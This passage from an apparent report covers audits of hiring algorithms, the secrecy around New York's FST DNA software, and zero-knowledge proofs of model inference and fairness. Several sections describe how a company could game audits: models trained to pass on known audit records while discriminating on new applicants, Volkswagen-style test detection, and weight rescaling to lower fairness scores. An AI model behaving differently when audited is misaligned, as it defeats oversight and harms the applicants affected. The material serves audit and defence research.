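If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, 330 of 600 white applicants and 170 of 400 Black applicants score above the median. The rates are 330/600 = 55 percent and 170/400 = 42.5 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 42.5/55 = 0.77. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.77 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a discrimination claim.

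The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, so an employer could comply without publishing anything relevant to the collective in Mobley's case.

An audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a good overall ratio can also hide a bad ratio at one employer. For example, suppose one employer's version selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 25 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5, while the other employers in the pool select 450 of 900 from each group. Together they select 50 percent of white applicants and 47.5 percent of Black applicants, so the first employer can post a ratio of 0.95.

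For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found only 18 posted audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse figures were more inclined to decide that the law did not apply to them.

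DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective." His auditors identified 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them. The city agreed to most of his recommendations.

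A rejected applicant who does find an audit can use it as a lead. Mobley's first complaint failed partly because he could not show a broad disparity, and a published ratio of 0.77 for Black applicants would have given him a figure to cite. He still would not know his own score, whether the tool had misread his résumé, or whether he would have got an interview without the tool. The law also gives applicants no right to have a rejection reconsidered. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

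### Colorado and California

Colorado has moved from regulating discrimination by these systems towards giving individuals something they can act on. In May 2026 it repealed its 2024 AI act, which had not yet taken effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including those about jobs, so an employer cannot avoid it merely by having a recruiter make the final choice.

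Under Colorado's revised AI law, a company must explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* also lists rights to correct data and to meaningful human review, and a duty to keep records for three years. If an employer had the wrong employment dates for an applicant, she could correct them and ask a person to review the decision. Neither Local Law 144 nor the federal statutes would let her insist on this. The explanation need not contain a formula, so companies can probably give it without revealing a trade secret.

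ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new act drops the earlier one's duty of care and annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so an applicant who gets a useless explanation can complain but not sue under the act. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the liability for another's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026), which changes vendors' incentives.

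California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect in October 2025 under the same statute that Mobley's co-plaintiffs invoke. They do not entitle applicants to an explanation or an appeal, but they make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. An employer with good test results therefore has a reason to present them, but would then risk losing any privilege over the data behind them.

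The state's privacy regulator has adopted separate rules, and companies already using automated tools for decisions about jobs, loans or housing must comply by January 1, 2027. People can ask for the logic and outcome of a decision. They can also opt out of automated decisions unless an exception applies, such as when the company lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. The rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, a narrower test than Colorado's. Workday's customers could argue, as Workday does, that their recruiters make the decisions.

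The California rules also let a company leave trade secrets out of its explanation. The company makes the first judgment about what counts as a trade secret, whereas the CJEU requires a European firm to show the disputed material to an authority or court and let it decide.

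## A proof that the approved program was used: New York's DNA software

New York City's crime laboratory also chose to withhold the code of its DNA software, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and for five years no judge overruled it. A defence expert who read the code in 2016 found an undisclosed function that discarded data. Bamberger and colleagues use the episode to show how a zero-knowledge proof could establish that a result presented in court came from the program a regulator approved.

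### Approval, then five years of secrecy

The laboratory belongs to the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which began developing FST in 2008 to calculate likelihood ratios for mixed DNA samples. Its staff presented the program repeatedly to the DNA subcommittee of the state's Commission on Forensic Science, which oversees the laboratory. They won approval and began using FST in criminal cases in 2011. When state judges admitted the results, they relied on that approval and on the laboratory's own validation studies.

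ProPublica reported that the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases before retiring it at the start of 2017, and that about 50 jurisdictions elsewhere in the country sent samples to the laboratory. The laboratory called the code proprietary and would not show it to defence lawyers or give their experts a copy of the program to run.

One defence team tried to manage without either, according to a lawyer's account published by CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics. The lawyer's colleague recruited college interns trained in mathematics and computer science, and the team wrote its own version of FST, called reQBT, and ran it on the data from FST's validation study. The two programs gave the same answer in many cases but different answers in others, and the team could not tell whether FST or reQBT was wrong.

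The code became available through the prosecution of Kevin Johnson for possessing guns. Police had found two guns in his ex-girlfriend's Bronx apartment, where he was staying. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand over the code. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that she found the code relevant and admissible, at least at a hearing on FST's reliability. She also held that the laboratory had no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code, though she put it under a protective order.

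### The function that discarded data

Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later asked to see TrueAllele's code on Corey Pickett's behalf, read FST's code for Johnson. He found that the program sometimes dropped a locus from its calculation without notifying the user. It added up the frequencies of the alleles detected at the locus, and dropped the locus if the total was 97 percent or more in any of four reference populations.

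There may have been a sensible motive for this. If nearly every common allele turns up at a locus, finding a suspect's alleles among them hardly implicates him. But if he has a rare allele that is missing from the sample, the same locus is evidence in his favour. FST's overall figure came from multiplying the ratios for the separate loci:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Suppose a sample has three loci with ratios of 20, 10 and 0.05. The product is 10, which is weak evidence against the suspect. If the program drops the third locus, the product becomes 200. Dropping a locus with a ratio above 1 would help the suspect instead. In a later test, more than 23 percent of mixtures from two or three people lost at least one locus under the changed code, but that figure does not show how many defendants the function hurt.

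Adams wrote that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned." He argued that someone must have added the function after the validation studies and the state's approval, on which judges had relied. In a July 2017 affidavit, Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, described a revision that probably introduced it. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* covers the affidavit, which prosecutors had obtained for other cases. Soon after casework began in early 2011, Lien and his colleagues discovered a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew results. They took FST offline, rewrote parts of it, ran what Lien called a "performance check," and resumed casework that July. They did not tell the state commission or repeat the full validation study.

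The laboratory answered that Adams's criticisms were cosmetic and that FST's calculations were reliable. Its lawyer told Caproni that the laboratory stood behind the science and that redactions in the published expert statements had worsened misunderstandings of the code. The protective order barred Johnson's lawyers and experts from discussing what they had read. ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order in September 2017, and the laboratory did not oppose the request. She lifted it in October, and the reporters put the code online.

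Judges continued to disagree about whether to admit FST results. Mark Dwyer, a state judge, excluded them from two cases in 2014 and from two more in October 2017, when he noted that no other laboratory had adopted the software. The federal appeals court for New York later allowed FST evidence in *United States v. Jones*, according to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method*.

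### One fixed rule for everyone

While Johnson's lawyers were fighting over the code, a group of computer scientists and lawyers was working on a way to check a program without reading it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an authority commit to its decision rule before deciding any cases and then prove in zero knowledge that each decision came from that rule. Its aim, quoted by Bamberger and colleagues, was to let the public confirm that decisions follow "a specific predetermined policy rather than the arbitrary whim of a decisionmaker." Kroll and his co-authors call this procedural regularity, and it protects people from officials who make exceptions or change the rule once they see who has applied.

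A proof that the approved rule was used does not protect people from a bad rule. In 2013 a Treasury inspector general reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had picked out organisations for extra scrutiny by looking for words such as "tea party" in their names. According to figures that Bamberger and colleagues cite, IRS employees flagged every conservative group that applied for tax exemption over two years and fewer than a third of the progressive ones. The IRS could have committed to the keyword list in advance and given valid proofs that it applied the list to every applicant, but the conservative groups would still have had the same complaint.

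Bamberger and colleagues therefore propose adding a board that would decide publicly how to certify an audit program, for instance by setting criteria for keywords or by running the program on a sample of cases to look for bias. Each audit notice would come with a proof that a certified program had selected the organisation. Taxpayers would know how the board certifies programs, but not which program had selected them or how it worked.

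### The protocol, step by step

The plan for a DNA program works the same way and relies on a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a document and anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The regulator writes a document that specifies the approved program.
2. It attaches a cover letter stating that the program passed its review, and signs the letter and the specification together.
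3. The prosecution runs the program on the DNA data D and obtains a result T. It presents T in court with a zero-knowledge proof that there is a document X and a signature S for which three things hold:
   - X includes the regulator's cover letter;
   - Ver(V, X, S) = 1, where V is the regulator's public key and Ver is the procedure for checking signatures;
   - the program specified in X, run on D, outputs T.
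4. The court and the defendant check the proof with verification software.

The defendant sees D, T and V. X and S stay secret, so all he learns about the program is that the regulator signed it and that it gave this result. Johnson could have compared D with the laboratory's measurements of the swabs and checked the figure of 66 million without anyone on his side reading the code.

The first step requires most of the judgment. If the regulator signs one exact executable file, the laboratory will need a new approval whenever it changes computers. If the regulator signs a description in a higher-level programming language, the laboratory can move the program to a new machine, but the proof then establishes less about what that machine does. New York's commission never specified whether fixing a bug in the program or recompiling it would end its approval, so the laboratory's employees decided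 for themselves. Professional guidance calls for new validation after a "significant" change, but experts disagree about which changes are significant. The protocol proposed by Bamberger and colleagues would require the regulator to answer that question in advance, which they count as a benefit.

The statement in the third step requires only that some signed document exists, so a proof could rely on a version that the regulator has since replaced. Suppose the regulator signs version 1 in 2010 and a corrected version 2 in 2011. Version 1 gives a ratio of 5,000 for a suspect and version 2 gives 50. The signature on version 1 is still genuine, so a prosecutor could present the 5,000 with a valid proof, and the defendant could not tell which version had produced it. The regulator could prevent this by numbering its approvals, publishing a list of those still in force, and requiring each proof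 to state the number of the approval it relies on.

### Testing the protocol on FST

If New York had required such proofs in 2011, the laboratory could not have resumed casework that July with a rewritten program under the old approval. It would have had to either ask the commission to sign the new version or present results without a proof, and the first defendant to receive such a result could have noticed that the proof was missing. Instead, five years passed before a defendant's determined lawyers persuaded a federal judge to order disclosure. The best argument for the protocol is that it checks the version in every case, including those of people who plead guilty and never hire an expert.

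A new signature would not necessarily have stopped the laboratory from discarding loci. The commission might have signed the rewritten program after reading the laboratory's summary of the changes. It would have found the function that discarded loci only if its own reviewers had read the code or demanded a new validation study that tested for it.

FST also had a fault that a proof would not have revealed. According to Lien, the mathematical problem was in the program the laboratory was already using in early 2011, apparently the approved version. A defendant that spring would have received a valid proof that the laboratory had used the approved program, even though the result was skewed. The protocol might also have delayed the repair, because the laboratory could not have used the corrected program until the commission signed it.

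A worse case is a program whose maker builds in the fault before approval. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) introduces its system of proofs with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company had programmed diesel engines to recognise a laboratory test and change their behaviour during it. A proof that the approved software was running would not have exposed this, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. The owner of an unfair model can try something similar during a fairness audit.

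The protocol also does not verify the data, so it could not have shown that a swab came from the revolver rather than the pistol.

Adams, by contrast, found a problem that nobody outside the laboratory had known to ask about, so nobody would have requested a proof that FST did not drop loci. Bamberger and colleagues concede that replacing disclosure with proofs could lose "serendipitous value," meaning discoveries that people make while looking through material for something else. The reQBT team had at least noticed a discrepancy. A proof would have assured them that the approved program, or a changed one, had produced the differing figure, but they still would not have known which program was wrong.

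A more detailed statement could have helped them. The laboratory might have disclosed the ratio for each locus and proved that these ratios multiplied to the total, without revealing any code. Anyone who compared the list with the measurements could then have noticed a missing locus. Someone would still have had to think of asking for these ratios when the regulator drew up the statement.

Such a compromise was unnecessary for FST. The city laboratory that wrote the software had no sales to protect, and a suspect could not have used the code to change the DNA he had already left on a gun. Bamberger and colleagues write that there was "no good reason" to keep FST secret, and they offer the protocol for a hypothetical program like it whose owner does have a good reason.

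The authors also worry that proofs could make unjustified secrecy easier. Blacking out documents by hand is slow, which encourages parties to disclose more than they must. If a proof were easy to produce, they might disclose less, even where disclosing more would harm nobody. A laboratory that had offered Johnson's predecessors a valid proof in 2012 could have told the judge that those defendants did not need the code. That argument might well have succeeded under a test like New Jersey's in Pickett's case, which requires defendants to show a particular need.

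### What a proof costs

The computation needed to produce a proof depends mainly on how many calculations the program performs. Most of the research concerns neural networks, programs that learn large sets of numerical weights from data, and most of it concerns proofs of inference. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) surveyed the field and found far less work on proving how someone prepared the data or trained the model. Idaho's home-care formula went wrong at those stages.

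In *Show Me You Comply*, Scaramuzza and colleagues timed four kinds of proof on a virtual machine with eight processor cores. The first two networks in the table are small general examples, and the other two recognise images such as handwritten digits. The columns show the average time to make one proof.

| Network | ezkl | SNARK | STARK | GKR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feed-forward | 0.49 s | 0.75 s | 315 s | – |
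| Small convolutional | 1.4 s | 0.80 s | 2,608 s | – |
| MNIST convolutional | 18.3 s | 4.2 s | – | – |
| LeNet-5 | 65.7 s | 18.8 s | – | 0.33 s |

Checking a proof took well under a second in every case. Proving time depends heavily on the method, and the slowest proof for LeNet-5 took about 200 times as long as the fastest. A credit formula that multiplies 40 pieces of data by 40 weights is simpler than any of these networks, so a lender could probably prove each score in about a second, which is too little computing time to justify refusing.

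Large language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or parts of words), perform far more calculations. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues built proofs for cases where a company might substitute a smaller model to save money. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper from the company MoonMath.ai, includes their system and an earlier one, zkLLM, in a comparison and also presents a new prover. The AI company Anthropic announced a fourth system, FlashProve, on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users cannot currently check whether a reply came from the model the developer named or from a secret substitute.

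| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 s on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the machines and text lengths differ. FlashProve also benefits from a model that uses only about 16 billion of its weights per token. Even so, a company can now prove the output of a very large model in minutes on one graphics processor. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

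Generating the proof still takes much longer than generating the answer. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model takes to process the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A company might accept such an overhead to prove a few hundred loan refusals, but hardly to prove every one of millions of answers a day.

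Sable would not suit a lender with a secret model, though, because its proofs leak information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, so a lender that issued 500 a day would expose its model in about 38 days. Each proof is also large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and takes 19 seconds to check. Solberg intends the present version for models whose weights are already public and for auditors. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and take up about 19 megabytes.

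### Proving the model that made the decision

All four systems prove calculations on whole numbers, but companies normally run language models on rounded decimals. The developers therefore build a whole-number copy of the model and prove what the copy does. Solberg found that Sable's copy chose the same next token as the original at 86 percent of positions in a standard text. Copies of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

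A copy that is nearly as good as the live model may still be the wrong program for someone contesting a decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.600, and the live model gives an applicant 0.599 while the copy gives her 0.601. The lender cannot use the copy to prove the refusal it sent her. If the rounding had gone the other way, it could have proved a refusal that the live model never made. Using the whole-number version to make the decisions solves this problem. Solberg accepts this condition and wrote software to run Sable's copy for users, at 79 percent of the speed of a common alternative when serving many people at once.

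Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the copy altogether. The company runs its normal model, records the intermediate values, and then proves that a random selection of the steps was correct, within the small errors that rounding allows. This is a good way to catch a company that routes customers to a cheaper model, because then nearly every step is wrong. The guarantee is weaker for one person, such as a rejected applicant, whose whole result may be a single word that she needs to be right. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Reducing that share to 10 percent raises the number of sampled steps from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6.

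FlashProve fits her situation better. According to Solberg, each proof by default covers only one token, the model's top prediction for what comes next. That would be a serious limit for a long letter but could be enough for a model that outputs "approve" or "deny."

The DNA programs TrueAllele and STRmix search for explanations of a sample partly at random, so two runs on the same data can give somewhat different ratios. If the statement to be proved didn't specify the random numbers, a laboratory could run the program twenty times and prove the highest result. To prevent this, a court could supply a number from which the program derives its random choices, as the customer does in Solberg's design for language models. The timings above all concern neural networks, so they don't show how long such a proof would take.

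### Proofs in front of a judge or regulator

Caproni had to decide whether Johnson could see the code, and the judges in New Jersey and Spain faced similar requests. None of them ruled on whether a zero-knowledge proof would have been enough. The two detailed proposals for legal use are hypothetical. Bamberger and colleagues imagine a program like FST with a better reason for secrecy, and Scaramuzza and colleagues imagine a bank that proves to an auditor which model produced its credit-risk scores. It is not established whether any court or regulator has accepted a proof of inference in a real dispute.

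A prosecutor could reasonably argue that such a proof supports admitting FST's results. Judges admitted them partly because the state had approved the program, and a proof would show that the approval covered the version used in the case. The proof would not persuade a judge like Dwyer, who doubted whether scientists accepted the method.

The defence could also question the verification software. FlashProve's developers had a computer check the mathematical argument that their protocol is secure, but Solberg points out that they only tested the program that runs the protocol. The defendant would still be better placed than with TrueAllele, because the developers of Sable and FlashProve have published their code, so an expert could read and run the verification software even if the DNA program stayed secret.

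In the imagined bank audit, the system returns "compliant" if the declared model produced the score, and the auditor can then issue a compliance certificate. The proof establishes only which model ran, but a refused borrower could easily take "compliant" to mean that the refusal was lawful. A regulator would therefore have to be careful about what it announced.

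## Zero-knowledge proofs of group fairness, and how an unfair model can pass

A proof that a lender used the approved program does little to help a refused applicant if that program discriminates. Several teams of computer scientists have therefore built systems that produce fairness certificates. Most certify demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups. Some also certify equalised odds, which compares those rates separately among people who would have repaid a loan and people who would not.

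### A true certificate and a wrong refusal

Suppose a lender's program approves 300 of 600 men (50 percent) and 196 of 400 women (49 percent), a gap of one percentage point. If the auditor allows a gap of up to five points, the lender can prove in zero knowledge that its program passes, and the certificate will be true.

One of the 204 refused women has a default on her record that belongs to someone else, and the program would have approved her without it. Correcting the record raises the women's approvals to 197 of 400, or 49.25 percent, and narrows the gap to 0.75 percentage points. The lender passes either way. The auditor has no reason to open her file, and she cannot use the certificate to prove the error in it.

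The certificate does not limit the number of such mistakes either. If bad records had led the lender to deny loans to 60 of the men and 40 of the women, correcting all 100 decisions would raise both approval rates by ten points. The gap would still be one point, so the certificate would be true both before and after the corrections.

The lender might cite its certificate in reply to her complaint, but a court should give it very little weight, because a comparison of two group averages shows little about her individual file. The certificate would matter more in a disparate impact case like Derek Mobley's, where a gap of one point would be good evidence for the defendant if the people in the test resembled the real applicants. The main designs differ in how they try to ensure that resemblance.

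### A proof about training

The earliest of the three designs covers decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions, such as whether they earn more than $30,000. In *Confidential-PROFITT*, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) worry that an audit's result can depend heavily on which test records the auditor picks. They certify the learning method instead, reasoning that a fair method will produce a fair tree.

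The company trains its tree with a method that enforces fairness to an adjustable degree. It then commits to the tree and the training records, and proves that the paths those records take through the tree stay within set fairness bounds. According to a survey of the field, *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), the proof establishes only that the finished tree is a valid and fair result for the training data. It does not retrace the training, which saves a great deal of computing. Shamsabadi and colleagues needed less than two minutes per tree on four standard datasets, which cover reoffending, local crime rates, credit card defaults and incomes. They also extended the system to groups of trees that decide together.

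An auditor who receives this proof knows that the hidden tree is fair to the people in a hidden file that the company chose. If a lender commits to training records in which men and women have almost identical finances, its tree may pass and then refuse women far more often than men among real applicants. Luck and colleagues point out that the design assumes the company will commit to its training data honestly. This is a large assumption in a system meant for auditors who do not trust the company.

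*Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* describes a similar system in which anyone can check the proof, not only an auditor who exchanges messages with the company. A refused applicant could verify it herself, though the proof would still be about how the model treats groups, not about her own decision.

### A proof from weights and averages

*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that calculates a fairness score from the model's secret weights and a few public facts about the population, such as average incomes from a census. It uses no individual records. The company proves that it calculated the score correctly from the weights it committed to.

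The calculation is easiest to follow for logistic regression, which converts a weighted total of a person's features to an output between 0 and 1. For each feature i, with weight wᵢ, let dᵢ be the difference between the two groups' averages and rᵢ the furthest that anyone lies from the average of her own group. Then

score = ¼ |w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ| + ½ (|w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ).

The first part measures how much the average differences between the groups affect the model's output, and the second allows for variation within each group. The fractions come from the shape of the conversion curve, whose slope never exceeds one quarter. For neural networks, FairZK applies a similar calculation layer by layer.

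The score is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average outputs, and it holds for any population that fits the public facts. Unfortunately, the limit is usually too high to rule anything out. Suppose a lender uses one feature with a weight of 4, the group averages differ by 0.2, and nobody is more than 0.5 from her group's average. The score is ¼ × 0.8 + ½ × 2 = 1.2, but no gap can exceed 1 anyway. Every score that Zhang and colleagues report for their models is above 1, as in these examples:

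| Data | Model | Measured gap | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adult (incomes) | Logistic regression, unadjusted | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Adult | Logistic regression, most adjusted for fairness | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Logistic regression, partly adjusted | 0.153 | 2.25 |
| German (credit) | Logistic regression, most adjusted | 0.021 | 8.80 |
| Adult | Neural network, most adjusted | 0.007 | 54.79 |

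Among models of the same type on the same data, those with smaller gaps had lower scores. Between datasets, the order can reverse. The German credit model has a much smaller gap than the COMPAS model but almost four times the score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose. They propose adjusting scores for model size or publishing reference scores for each model type, so that a company could prove that its model does better than a comparable public one.

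A lender could also lower its score without changing any decisions. In the one-feature example, suppose it approves everyone whose output is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted total is positive. Dividing the weight by 100 lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.012, but the same totals are still positive, so the lender approves the same people. Their outputs are now all close to 0.5, and the score limits only the gap in average outputs, not the gap in approvals. Before relying on a low score, an auditor would have to require a fixed scale for the weights or a proof about final decisions.

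FairZK's main advantage is speed. On one core of a laptop, it took 3 milliseconds to prove the score of a logistic regression model for the Adult data and 0.47 seconds for a small neural network. A network with 47 million weights took 343 seconds, and its proof was 1.2 gigabytes. If the facts about the population come from a private dataset, its owner can prove them separately, which took another 13.6 seconds for Adult.

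The same experiments show that a model can score well on a fairness measure and still make poor decisions. One neural network for the COMPAS data had a measured gap of 0.249 and an accuracy of 67 percent. After the strongest adjustment, its gap was zero to three decimal places, but its accuracy had fallen to 52 percent, barely better than chance.

### A proof about decisions in use

The third design, *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), tests decisions about real applicants. It combines a check before launch with an audit of what the company did afterwards. For a lender, it would work as follows.

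1. **Certification.** The lender trains its model however it likes. It then looks for a separate cut-off score for each group that brings the approval rates together on a calibration dataset, and commits to the model, the cut-offs and the dataset. It proves the model's decision on every record in the dataset, and then proves that the gap between the groups' approval rates is no more than a public limit, θ.

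2. **Answering applicants.** The applicant signs her data and sends it to the lender, which returns a signed decision. Her software then computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the data and the decision, and sends it to the auditor. The auditor cannot read her data from the fingerprint, but nobody can later alter the record without breaking the match.

3. **Counting the decisions.** At the audit, the lender commits to the records of all its applicants and proves that the gap across all of them is no more than θ. The auditor learns how many people belong to each group but does not see their files.

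4. **Checking a sample.** The auditor and the lender run a procedure that picks ν applicants at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the certified model made the recorded decision and that the record matches the fingerprint the applicant sent.

The last step catches a lender that certifies one model and uses another, or that edits its records before the audit. To move the measured gap by an amount ε, the lender has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. The chance that a random sample of ν people from that group misses all of them is at most (1 − ε/2)^ν, so

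probability of catching the lender ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

Franzese and colleagues recommend checking 7,600 records, 3,800 from each group. A lender that shifted the gap by one percentage point would then have about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. For a shift of a quarter of a point, the chance would be just under one in a hundred. The required sample does not grow with the number of applicants, so the audit remains practical for a large lender.

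This sampling gives a single applicant very little protection. If the lender has a million applicants, half from each group, the sample includes 3,800 of the 500,000 in her group, so her chance of being in it is 0.76 percent. A lender that used a harsher model on her alone would almost certainly go undetected. Even if it did this to 50 people, it would have about a two in three chance of avoiding detection. Her signed decision would help to settle who lied if a check failed, but she would need a proof of inference to learn whether the certified model had made the decision.

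Even if the lender follows every step, when it approves men at 0.60 and women at 0.55, a man who scores 0.58 is refused a loan that a woman with the same score would get. A lender or employer that did this in the United States could face a claim of intentional discrimination. A cautious company might try to leave out the separate cut-offs, since OATH's audit could also accept a model whose approval rates are already close without them.

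The guarantees depend on the lender, the auditor and the applicants not colluding, on applicants giving true information, and on someone checking that the applicants exist. Without that check, a lender could close its gap by inventing 1,000 successful female applicants. The system also needs to know each applicant's group, and the Workday case showed that this information can be missing.

Franzese and colleagues tested OATH on five datasets of 800 to 45,222 records, with all parties simulated on one laptop. For logistic regression, certification took between 10 seconds and just under three minutes, and each applicant waited about a quarter of a second for an answer. An audit of 7,600 records took roughly 83 to 85 minutes, most of which was spent matching records with fingerprints.

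The largest neural network tested with OATH had 130 weights. For a network with 42.5 million weights, the OATH paper estimates about 115 days of computing per million applicants, compared with about 17 years to prove every decision. These figures are dated, because OATH can use any proof of inference and those proofs have become much faster. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the logistic regression part with newer methods and could prove 7,600 decisions in about a second. They treat that time as a lower limit on OATH's running time.

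A newer version of the paper, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, emphasizes the data a company receives after launch. A certificate based on a fixed dataset can become misleading even if the company is honest, for instance when a lender whose model was certified on applicants from one city starts to advertise in another.

| | Confidential-PROFITT | FairZK | OATH |
|---|---|---|---|
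| Type of model | Decision trees and groups of trees | Logistic regression and fully connected neural networks | Any model that gives scores, if a proof of inference exists for it |
| What the company proves | The hidden tree is fair on hidden training records | The hidden weights and public averages give this score | The gap in recorded decisions is within the limit, and the sampled decisions came from the certified model |
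| Who supplies the data | The company | A public agency or a data owner | Real applicants, after a first check on calibration data |
| Proving time | Under 2 minutes | 3 milliseconds to 343 seconds | About 84 minutes per audit for logistic regression |

### Learning the test in advance

Luck and colleagues show that a company can cheat in a fairness audit, much as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, if it knows the audit dataset beforehand. This is often realistic, because auditors use public datasets, and a business buying a model may give the vendor its test records before the vendor finishes the model.

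The company prepares its training data so that a model trained on it behaves fairly on the audit records and differently on everyone else. It does not have to break the cryptography or lie during the proof. The committed model did give those answers on those records, so the certificate is true. The auditor goes wrong by assuming the model will treat new people the same way.

Luck and colleagues tried this on six standard datasets, including COMPAS and two on credit. The audit set had 1,000 records, or 500 for the smallest dataset, and they held back 30 percent of the data to test the finished models on new people. In one test, a model could pass an audit that required 99 percent accuracy but be right on less than 30 percent of new records drawn from the same population.

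To test fairness, they compared men with women in three of the datasets. The gap in approval rates was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 on fresh records. A gap of 1 means that the model approves everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. They also tested a hypothetical insurer that saves money by denying claims. Its denial rate was normal in the audit but approached 100 percent on new cases.

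Customers would soon notice an insurer that denied every claim. A company that wanted to cheat would do better to aim for a certified gap of one point and a real gap of ten, which no single applicant could detect. The experiments included milder cases like this, and the method still worked when the company knew only a small part of the audit data.

The evidence is strongest for decision trees, for which Luck and colleagues also prove mathematically that the method works. The method also succeeded on XGBoost, a popular program that combines many trees. A neural network trained on employment data scored 89 percent in the audit and 70 percent on fresh records, a much smaller difference but still enough to mislead an auditor.

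Two obvious defences fail. An auditor could compare the training data with the audit data to check that both come from the same population, but standard statistical tests never flagged the doctored files. The auditor could also demand proof that the company trained its model correctly. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers such a proof for XGBoost, which lets a company show that it followed the training procedure on a committed dataset without revealing the data or the model. The cheating company would still pass, because it follows the procedure faithfully and the problem is in the dataset.

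Of the nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six are at least partly vulnerable. Three certify accuracy and are vulnerable if the auditor follows their designers' suggestion to use a public dataset. A fourth certifies the privacy of training data. The other two, Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA, certify group fairness. Confidential-PROFITT fails if the company does not commit to its real training data. P2NIA has the company supply both artificial test records and the model's answers, and does not use cryptography to prove that the answers came from the model.

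Three schemes resist the attack. OATH does so because its audit covers real applicants whose data the lender could not know when it committed to its model, although its first step alone would be vulnerable if the lender picked the calibration data. FairProof gives each person a separate certificate, so there is no audit dataset to learn. The third scheme, by Kang and colleagues, certifies accuracy and makes the company commit to its model before the client reveals the test records.

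FairZK was not among the nine. It has no audit records for a company to learn in advance, but a company could exploit the weakness in its score instead.

The criticism is more credible because some of it comes from people who helped design the older schemes. Nicolas Papernot, who worked on the attack, had also worked on Confidential-PROFITT, and Olive Franzese-McLaughlin had helped create OATH. They and their co-authors stress that the older schemes are not technically broken. Each scheme proves what it was designed to prove, but an auditor needs to know more.

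### Fixing the model before choosing the test

Luck and colleagues propose a simple change in the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh records at random, independently of the model and its training data, and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves that the committed model meets the fairness measure on those records.

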